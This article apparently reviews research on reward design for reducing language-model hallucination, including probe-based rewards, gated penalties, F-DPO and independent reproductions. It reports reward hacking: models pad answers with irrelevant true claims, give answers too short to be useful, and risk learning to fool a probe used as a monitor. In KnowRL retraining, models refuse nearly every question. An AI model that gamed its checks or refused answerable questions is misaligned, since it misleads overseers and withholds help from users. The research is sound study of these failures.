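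In the researchers' own experiments, one model earned this reward with answers too short to be useful, although the ICML summary says that models can't cheat it with vaguer or shorter answers. This happened when the penalty for drifting from the original model had a weight of 0.001, and a weight of 0.003 prevented it. The main Qwen3-8B model used 0.001 without losing much on AlpacaEval, so the safe setting probably depends on the model.

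The penalty for drifting from the original model matters because it should preserve much of the model's style and skill. In theory, with a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. All error-free answers have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor and their relative frequencies stay the same.

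Training a model to avoid errors can make its answers much shorter, because short answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose that before training, a model writes a short answer 10 per cent of the time and a detailed one 90 per cent of the time, and that 80 per cent of the short answers and 8 per cent of the detailed ones contain no errors. If training eliminated every answer with an error and kept the relative frequencies of the rest, 53 per cent of the model's answers would be short.

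The trained model kept its general skills. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent on PopQA and 48.8 per cent on GPQA, slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. Its reasoning and coding scores also stayed level or rose. This result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers stopped training if any skill score fell by more than 10 per cent. But the VeriScore model lost 23 per cent on AlpacaEval, so the rule doesn't seem to have protected it in the same way.

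### What one slip costs

An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for partial improvement, such as reducing the errors in a biography from ten to one. If 8 per cent of biographies are error-free, as in the earlier example, about half of all groups of eight contain no error-free answer and give GRPO no training signal. The reward also penalises a misspelt village name as heavily as a dangerous medical error.

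The checker's mistakes add to the problem. Suppose it wrongly finds a contradiction in 1 per cent of true claims, and these errors are independent. A perfect answer with 50 claims would lose its reward 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a perfect answer with three claims. Even a fairly reliable checker would therefore push the model towards shorter answers.

### Taking the reward from inside the model

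In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a source of reward that takes fewer resources. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, instead of searching the web at every training step or asking the model to state its confidence in each claim.

The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about 5 million claims from long answers by Gemma 3 12B. It labelled 65 per cent of the claims as supported and 23 per cent as unsupported, and reached no verdict on the rest. They used these labels to train one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether each one was false.

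When the second probe gives a claim at least a 70 per cent chance of being false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it, and the model writes a short addition to the text. Two more probes estimate whether a correction or a retraction has resolved the error, and this estimate is the reward. A language model also checks that the addition is readable and specific. The reward is up to 0.95 for a good correction, up to 0.65 for a good retraction, because retracting is easier, and zero for keeping the claim.

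After training, the system inserts these additions while the model is writing, and the model continues from there. In one answer, the model wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. It then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked purchase in that year and advised the reader to check the source. The retraction was successful, since the Commission had blocked the deal in 2019.

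### Where the 58 per cent came from

The headline result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations. It combines three effects, which the published counts make it possible to separate.

| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction added, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with additions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
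| The same, after counting errors resolved and introduced | 7.4 | 13% |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 per cent. The largest part, 35 per cent, comes from keeping the additions in the text, which seems to reduce errors in what the model writes next. The number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the improvement didn't come simply from making far fewer claims. The last 13 per cent is a net figure, because the additions resolved about 3.1 errors per answer but the model also changed about 0.9 true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged.

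Much of the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the same probes and inserted additions, the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent, and fine-tuning it on examples raised this to 39 per cent. The headline system also chose the best of 32 possible additions, which contributed little more than 1 percentage point.

The system caught 56 per cent of the false claims that remained in the trained model's answers. Of those it caught, it corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent, and handled the other 42 per cent badly. The model kept 38 per cent of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged before training, but almost none afterwards. The reward encouraged this by giving no credit for keeping a claim.

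In about 3 per cent of answers, a bad addition disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

The researchers estimate that the probes cost $3,818 to run over the first 300 training steps, compared with at least $344,064 for Gemini with web search. This excludes the labels needed to train the probes, which would cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per search request. With the labels included, Gemini would cost between five and six times as much as the probes for a single run, instead of about 90 times as much, though later runs could reuse the probes.

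### Training against a probe

A probe can also monitor a model after release, because it may detect false claims that sound convincing. Using the probe as a reward could make it less reliable for this purpose, since the model could earn a high score either by being right or by learning to produce activations that mislead the probe. If it learned to mislead the probe, the model would still hallucinate and the probe would no longer detect it.

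Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new text. The trained model could affect the probes' readings only through the words it wrote, not by changing its own activations. It might still learn to write false corrections that the probes scored as correct. The team also never rewarded the model for lowering the reading of the probe that detects false claims. After training, 85 per cent of that probe's flags were still correct.

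Gemini's grades suggest that the model learned to fix errors and not just to satisfy the probes. Without choosing among several candidates, the model corrected or properly retracted 52 per cent of detected errors, up from 17 per cent. However, Gemini had also provided the labels for the probes, so its grades could miss any mistake it made consistently. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand for such mistakes.

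In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers used Gemma's written judgements of its own additions as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. Using probes worked better, but the training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers accept that the model might learn to evade the probes if it continued.

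## How can truth and usefulness be combined in one reward?

A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Refusing questions it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal, also makes a model less useful. For example, models trained with TruthRL's ternary reward gave fewer correct answers than they did under a binary reward. Losing those answers may be worthwhile to avoid many more wrong ones, but a model that could respond usefully in other ways might not have to lose so many.

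### Between a guess and a refusal

A model that doesn't know an exact birthday might still be able to say "sometime in autumn". If a question is ambiguous, the model could ask what the user means. It could also answer one part of a question and mark another as doubtful, or search for a missing fact. Common rewards treat these responses very differently.

| Response | Reward for matching a short reference answer | Reward for each true claim |
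|---|---|---|
| Less specific answer | Usually none | Full credit if true |
| Clarifying question | None, or the reward for abstaining | None, because it claims nothing |
| Partial answer with the doubtful part marked | One score for the whole answer | Credit for true claims, but none for the marking |
| Search | Only if the final answer is right | Only if it leads to more true claims |

Some methods do reward models for expressing doubt. RLCR scores the confidence a model states, and the probe-based reward in *Features as Rewards* gives credit for retracting a doubtful claim.

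Less specific answers need partial credit, because a reward that gives them nothing encourages guessing and one that gives them full credit encourages vagueness. Suppose an exact date earns 1, the right month 0.5, the right season 0.2 and any wrong answer −1. If a model is 25 per cent sure of the date, 60 per cent sure of the month and 90 per cent sure of the season, its expected reward is −0.5 for naming the date, −0.1 for the month and 0.08 for the season, so it does best by naming the season. If it were 80 per cent sure of the date, naming the date would be best, with an expected reward of 0.6. The credits are hard to set, because a season might satisfy someone who is curious but not someone filling in a form.

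*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) teaches this behaviour through fine-tuning instead of a reward. The researchers sample several answers from the model and look for what the answers have in common. If the dates differ but share a month, for example, the month can become the training answer. This only works if the model has partial knowledge. Two of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday shared a season, but it was the wrong season, so abstaining would still have been best.

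*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies the same idea to long text by making uncertain details less specific. A confidence threshold controls the trade-off between reliability and how much information remains. The paper also notes that judges in some evaluations are told to prefer specific answers, which would count against a model that did this.

The *AbstentionBench* (2025) test counts a clarifying question as a proper abstention if the user's request is unclear. That is reasonable for a test, but a ternary reward with the same categories would score a helpful question no higher than a flat "I don't know".

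*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes a reward that gives credit for asking questions. During training, the model interviews a simulated patient, and another language model scores the conversation against a list of clinical criteria. Rewarding only the total score led the model to ask redundant questions. Penalising the whole conversation for repetition reduced this redundancy but made the questioning much less logical.

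The Baichuan team therefore penalised only the exchange at fault, by multiplying the conversation's score by about 0.1 for that exchange. If a conversation scores 0.7 and its group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an ordinary exchange gets an advantage of +1 and an exchange that repeats a question gets −5.3. This reduced repetition and kept the conversation logical.

On 303 simulated cases, the finished model scored 74.9 for its questioning, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5.2-High and less than 55 for experienced doctors. However, the team designed the test, and it measures how much of a checklist the conversation covers, with about 29 items per case. A doctor who reached the right diagnosis with fewer questions would score lower.

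### Adding the goals together

The simplest way to combine several goals is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score for each goal by a weight and adds the results. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, give all three of their goals the same weight:

reward = format + answer + factual support

The format term is 1 if the response has the required structure and −1 otherwise. The answer term is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The factual term averages how well the evidence supports each claim in the model's reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

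Automatic checkers make mistakes, so the factual term also weights each verdict by reliability, from 0 to 1. To set the weight, the program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and checks the claim again. If the verdict hardly changes, the checker probably wasn't relying on that evidence, so that verdict gets less weight.

Even with equal weights, a correct answer affects the total reward more than factual reasoning does. A right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, while the factual terms of two responses always differ by less than 2. So if both responses have the right format, a lucky correct answer with invented reasoning scores higher than a wrong answer with true reasoning.

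The sum also does little to encourage abstention. If the grader marks "I don't know" as incorrect, a correctly formatted abstention with no factual claims earns 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A guess with a chance p of being right and a factual term f earns 2p + f on average. With f = −0.3, guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining only if p is above 15 per cent. But the model can avoid the factual penalty by guessing without making any claims in its reasoning, which earns 2p on average and is never worse than abstaining on that measure.

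FARCA also adjusts the training signal for the words that state each claim. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 but contains a claim with a support score of −0.8. If the verdict on it has a reliability weight of 0.7, the claim's words get 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.26, so training discourages the claim while encouraging the rest of the response. With a weight of 0.2, the claim's words get +0.64, so training still encourages the claim.

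Xie and colleagues used FARCA to train two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. Compared with rewards for format and answers alone, it raised the average score on four hallucination tests from 23.2 to 25.4 for Qwen and from 18.0 to 20.6 for Llama. Removing either the reliability weights or the word-level targeting lowered Qwen's average to about 24.4. Mathematics improved more, with Qwen's score on one test rising from 53.2 to 63.2, even though the mathematics problems used an ordinary correctness reward. The factual term doesn't obviously explain that gain, so it may not explain all of the improvement on the hallucination tests either.

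### Making one goal depend on another

A weighted sum of scores for usefulness and truth can rank an empty answer above an imperfect attempt. Suppose an answer has a usefulness score of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.3 for unsupported claims. Its total is −0.1, which is lower than the 0 given to an empty answer. If the penalty were reduced to a tenth for answers with low usefulness scores, the total would be 0.17, and the attempt would rank higher. Making the weight of one goal depend on the score for another is called gating.

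*Baichuan-M3* uses gating to protect weak answers from the hallucination penalty while the model is still learning the task. With a task score T, the program multiplies the penalty by

σ(10 × (T − 0.85) / 0.2)

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier is below 0.01 when T is under 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 when T exceeds 0.95. At T = 0.2 it is practically zero, so the weak answer keeps its full 0.2.

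A reward can also reverse the order of priority. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that count an easier goal only if the response reaches a set standard on a harder one. To reduce hallucination, such a reward could count usefulness only if the answer contains no errors. The table compares the three rules.

| Answer | Task score | Penalty | Simple sum | Baichuan-M3's gate | Usefulness only if error-free |
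|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, with errors | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Short, without errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good, with errors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Better, with errors | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0 |

As a side effect, Baichuan-M3's gate can lower the reward when the task score improves. With the same penalty, raising the task score from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the reward from 0.78 to 0.62, because the penalty takes effect faster than the task score rises. This can happen whenever the penalty is above 0.08. A model that doesn't remove its errors could then get a higher reward by staying mediocre than by improving at the task.

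An empty answer can also score above 0 under Baichuan-M3's actual scoring, which subtracts points for faults and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. If a case offers up to 30 points for merits and deducts up to 10 for faults, an empty answer scores 0.25 because it has no faults. Gating the hallucination penalty doesn't remove that advantage.

The measured trade-off was still favourable. With factual training, the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The share of claims that evidence refuted fell from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent, and the share it left uncertain fell from 3.6 to 2.1 per cent. The evaluation used a more careful version of the fact-checking system that had supplied the reward, so it could share some of that system's mistakes.

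In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations about as much as the gated one but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The gated version also merged repeated claims and gave more weight to central ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate. A smaller fixed penalty might have lowered the score less.

### Adding facts to learned preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO calculates a margin m, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It then reduces the loss −log σ(βm), where β is a constant. If people preferred a confident falsehood, DPO makes that falsehood more likely.

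*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a method called F-DPO, which labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and swaps the preference if people chose a hallucinated answer over a factual one. For example, if people preferred an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the preferred answer.

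F-DPO also demands a larger margin when only one answer is factual, by changing the loss to

−log σ(β(m − λ))

The ordinary loss has much less effect on the model once the model clearly favours the right answer. With β = 0.1 and m = 50, for example, the effect is below 1 per cent of the maximum. With the same β and m, setting λ to 100, the value used in the main experiments, keeps the effect above 99 per cent. If both answers have the same label, F-DPO leaves people's preference and the ordinary loss unchanged.

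The table shows hallucination rates on the researchers' test set, where GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

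Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. All seven hallucinated less with F-DPO than with DPO, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training, which contradicts the claim that F-DPO consistently improves on the base models. Helpfulness scores on the same test set rose for all seven.

On AlpacaEval, which has different questions, Qwen3-8B's helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and its hallucination rate rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that helpfulness may have fallen because training suppressed well-written but doubtful answers. Trading usefulness for truth in this way should have lowered the hallucination rate, so poor transfer to new questions fits both results better.

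GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training answers, and was told to count anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable as hallucinated. An honest answer like "sometime in autumn" could therefore get the same label as an invented date. F-DPO would then follow people's original preference between the two, and they might well have preferred the invented date.

### Accuracy against calibration

Accuracy and calibration can also conflict. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, measures both for models that choose from a fixed set of options. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the word stating its final choice. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 500 examples each of common-sense questions and content moderation, and also tested them on a related dataset for each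 task. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy / calibration error | OpenBookQA (new) | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% / 23% | 86.3% / 12% | 79.4% / 19% | 79.8% / 19% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.3% / 7% | 86.9% / 5% | 86.5% / 4% | 83.0% / 9% |
| GRPO | 79.8% / 19% | 91.1% / 8% | 88.5% / 11% | 84.6% / 15% |
| Combined loss | 78.4% / 13% | 92.5% / 3% | 88.9% / 8% | 85.4% / 10% |

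GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, but worse calibration. Before training, at least 94 per cent of sampled responses gave the final choice a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had almost no cautious examples to reinforce. When the researchers replaced a response's reasoning with reasoning for another option, the model switched its choice at least 92 per cent of the time and was still nearly certain, because the final choice just repeated the conclusion of the reasoning.

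The combined loss applies GRPO to every word except the final choice. If the choice is right, training pushes its probability towards 100 per cent. If it is wrong, training makes the probabilities of all the options more equal. Calibration was better than with GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy usually stayed similar, but the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

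Even perfect training with this loss would leave the model overconfident. If a choice between two options has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the average target is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 per cent. At the 89 per cent accuracy in the moderation test, the same calculation gives nearly 6 points of overconfidence, which may explain much of the remaining 8-point error.

### Why the same weights can have different effects

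Developers often tune reward weights on one model and task, but the same weights can fail on another. Liu and colleagues found that if one goal is much easier than the others, a model often optimizes mainly for that goal, regardless of the weights. In their mathematics experiments, giving the easier reward only when the model met the harder goal worked better than increasing the weight on the harder goal.

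The best settings also depend on the model's ability. The Baichuan team chose thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 from the distribution of its own model's task scores. A weaker model that never scored above 0.75 would face almost no penalty for false claims. With λ set to 100, F-DPO removed about nine-tenths of Qwen2.5-14B's hallucinations but increased Gemma-2-2B's. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend 100 as a default but warn that the best value may vary with the data, subject and model size.

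GRPO can change the effective weights of the reward terms even within one training run, because it divides the total reward by its standard deviation in each group. For example, six correctly formatted responses under FARCA's reward might include one with a factual term of 0.26 and five with 0.20. If all six answers are right, only the factual term varies, and the better-supported response gets an advantage of +2.24 while the others get −0.45. If three are right and three are wrong, the same 0.06 difference in the factual term changes the advantage by only about 0.06. The factual term therefore counts about 45 times as much in the first group.

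*Two is better than one* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the reward that varies more dominates the total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when the goals conflict. If the more useful answers in a group are also less accurate, the answers' total rewards may be almost equal. Dividing by the tiny spread in these totals then turns small grading errors into large advantages.

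Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. It performed better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics with a length limit, and coding, but these tasks did not test hallucination. A drawback for factual rewards is that separate normalisation would give the difference of 0.06 a large effect in both of the groups above, even if it came from a checker's mistake.

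### Is one number enough?

In principle, a single number can represent complicated priorities. If a developer can rank all possible answers consistently, some set of scores will reproduce that ranking, even if it includes a rule that no amount of detail makes up for a dangerous error. A weighted sum may be unable to express that rule, but a gated reward can. Training also has to combine the goals at some point, because it can only make each word more or less likely. GDPO normalises the rewards separately, then adds them up.

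The case for keeping objectives separate is that a total score doesn't show why an answer scored well. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives two answers in the same group the same advantage if their weighted totals are equal, however different their scores on each goal. An accurate but unhelpful answer could therefore receive the same training signal as a helpful but inaccurate one.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a more direct conflict, in which the changes that would most improve an overconfident model's accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. Its method rewards the words of the reasoning separately from those that state the confidence. The finding is compatible with the proof behind RLCR, which shows that one reward can favour both the best answer and accurate confidence. That proof establishes which response earns the most reward, but doesn't cover the steps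 training takes to get there, where the conflict occurs.

Truth and usefulness are harder to separate in this way, because the same words often determine both. For example, the specificity of an exact drug dose makes it both useful and risky. FARCA can apply a factual signal to the words that state a false claim, but it can't measure whether the user would have preferred a vaguer claim or none.

Preferences also differ between users and tasks. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend F-DPO for factual and safety-critical work, but not for creative writing. Letting users set the balance would avoid imposing one compromise on everyone, but models have not reliably followed even a single stated confidence threshold. Selective abstraction, the method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, could apply each user's threshold outside the model. It can make a detailed answer vaguer for a cautious user,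 but it can't restore details the model has learned in training to leave out.

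## Do models trained this way hallucinate less in independent tests?

The researchers who design a reward usually also choose the models, questions and graders used to test it. Independent evidence comes from people who train models with the same methods, or who test the models that companies release. The largest retraining study found small gains or none. Released models have clearly improved, but their developers rarely publish the rewards they used, so it is hard to tell how much those rewards contributed.

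### Five methods, rerun

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual:

- FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions. It then applies DPO, preferring answers with a larger share of supported claims.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable according to how factual they are, then trains on the labels.
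- KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, and adds terms for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO is the researchers' name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward for supported claims, detail and relevance.
- FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows something, writes the estimate into the prompt and rewards the model accordingly.

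The researchers first tried to repeat each method's own experiment. Where a developer had released a trained model, they tested that too.

| Method | What the experiment measured | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in supported biography claims over ordinary preference training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | How often a judge preferred it to ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
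| FactAlign | Gain in F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy of the released model on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Supported biography claims | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain on questions it classed as known | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five results reproduced in full, but the failures aren't equally strong evidence against the published results. FactGRPO's rerun used 400 updates, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so it can't show that the published result was wrong. In FLAME's rerun, the advantage on biographies was about half the published size, and the finding that the model was just as helpful did not reproduce. The original reward models were unavailable and the original judge had been retired, so the use of substitutes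 may explain part of the shortfall.

In an independent test on 190 prompts, FactAlign's released model reduced unsupported claims from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and increased supported ones from 30.5 to 32.4. A retrained version, which used a smaller model, got worse. The researchers had left out the general-purpose preference data included in the original training. They think the gain depends on those data, but they didn't retrain with them to check.

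KnowRL's result reproduced, but the accuracy score leaves out refused questions. On 500 questions, the released model refused 93.0 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the model it started from. Correct answers fell from 9 to 2, and accuracy rose only because the released model attempted 35 questions instead of 449. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, so it did hallucinate far less. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, refusing every question would have been better still.

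Training KnowRL from the beginning also showed how easily a model can learn to refuse almost every question. When refusing earns a reward of 1, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. In four of the researchers' five runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 per cent of the time. In the fifth, which began with fine-tuning on examples and used the paper's learning rate, it refused only 0.2 per cent of the time. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The published code uses a rate ten times higher than the paper's, and with that rate the model ended up refusing almost every question even after the same fine-tuning.

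FAITH had the opposite problem, as the trained model almost never refused to answer the questions that FAITH classed as unknown to it. These made up between 17 and 56 per cent of each test set.

### The same five on one model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and evaluated the resulting models with the same tests and graders. The tests included SimpleQA; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; about 490 requests for biographies; and about 250 other factual requests. The rates of wrong answers in the table are 100% minus the published rates of correct answers and abstentions.

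| Training | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / abstained | TruthfulQA: correct / wrong / abstained | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 | 29.8 | 28.1% |
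| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model on either set of short questions. The only two significant gains were on biographies, after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had a higher share of supported claims than the untrained model because it answered with a few words. FactGRPO had a higher F1, 0.342 against 0.325, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims they expected in a biography from 20 to 23.

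On SimpleQA, FactGRPO and FAITH produced many more wrong answers than the untrained model, which declined to answer about four fifths of the questions. FactGRPO declined far fewer and FAITH almost none. Wrong answers rose from 15 per cent of questions to 53 per cent with FactGRPO and 95 per cent with FAITH, while correct answers rose by less than 2 percentage points. FLAME declined slightly more questions than the untrained model, and gave 37 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones per 1,000 questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lost about 7 correct ones, but the difference between 2 and 7 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

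The rewards probably didn't cause the damage. Four of the methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers also tested those models before the reward or preference stage that follows. FactGRPO's model was already getting 53 per cent of SimpleQA questions wrong, and FAITH's was getting 95 per cent wrong. The later stage changed accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points for any of the four. For those methods, the comparison therefore reflects the fine-tuning examples more than the rewards.

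This makes it a weak test of whether rewards can reduce hallucination. The researchers trained each method once, with less computation than the original experiments and only a small set of added parameters. They didn't include TruthRL, RLCR or the binary retrieval-augmented reward. In separate reruns by Zhang, Wang and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, TruthRL still learned to abstain selectively and RLCR still improved calibration. Both teams were comparing these methods with ones they preferred, so they had little reason to favor TruthRL or RLCR.

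### Rewards for length, format and brevity

If a reward measures factuality, training on it should produce answers that score higher both on that reward and on other tests of factuality. Amatya and colleagues checked this by scoring every method's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's answers because these were too short to compare.

Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's rewards scored their own models' answers higher than the untrained model's. FactGRPO's did so because every other model's answers failed its format check and received the minimum score. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, although none of the benchmarks did.

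Some of these failures come from using a reward on a task it doesn't fit. KnowRL checks facts by looking up Wikipedia pages by title, but an open request doesn't come with a title. FAITH fine-tunes on short reference answers, and its reward model accepts a response if the reference contains it. Fine-tuning shrank the average biography from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. Answers that short can make very few false claims, but they don't provide the biography requested.

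FactGRPO's reward still gives credit for true but irrelevant claims, which the researchers call "filler", even though its relevance term was meant to discourage them. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model said it wasn't sure it knew of him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1 for factual support and nothing for relevance, which could have added only 0.1. A short, honest "I don't know" would have earned nothing for factual support, because it makes no claims to check.

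Each method that answered at length produced filler in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies, or about two fifths. FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. The reward does allow this, but their figures don't show that it caused the filler in this experiment. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's score for biographies by 6.8 percentage points and FactGRPO's by 4.1. On the other factual requests, the untrained model lost 12.7 points and FactGRPO lost more, 15.3. A model that already pads its answers before training will keep doing so if the reward doesn't discourage it.

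The true amount of filler is also likely to be lower than measured. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and in cases where two human checkers agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55 per cent of its removals.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

The most relevant independent test of the finished products most people use, rather than 8-billion-parameter research models, is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal changes nothing. The final score runs from −100 to 100. TruthRL's ternary reward uses the same rule, with the same 50 per cent threshold for answering.

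The benchmark also gives each model a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving part of the answer.

This makes a large difference for the two imaginary models compared earlier. Model A, with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, has a hallucination rate of 30/40, or 75 per cent. Model B, with 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 abstentions, has a rate of 20/80, or 25 per cent, even though half of its answers are wrong, compared with a third of Model A's.

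According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model at that point, 57 per cent, but a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. That rate covers only the 43 per cent of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually guessed. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were lower, at 36 and 50 per cent.

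The next table shows GPT-5.5 alongside two of the leading models as of 1 November 2026. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so GPT-5.5's results aren't directly comparable with the other two models' results.

| Model | Edition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
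| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | 86% | ≈20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable answered the most questions correctly and would rank first if wrong answers carried no penalty, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon is better than Fable if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one.

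Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. It wasn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate is therefore of little use without the accuracy figure.

These scores are much higher than a year earlier. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as correct ones. The rise to 54 came even though removing easy questions lowered most models' scores. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the rise, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

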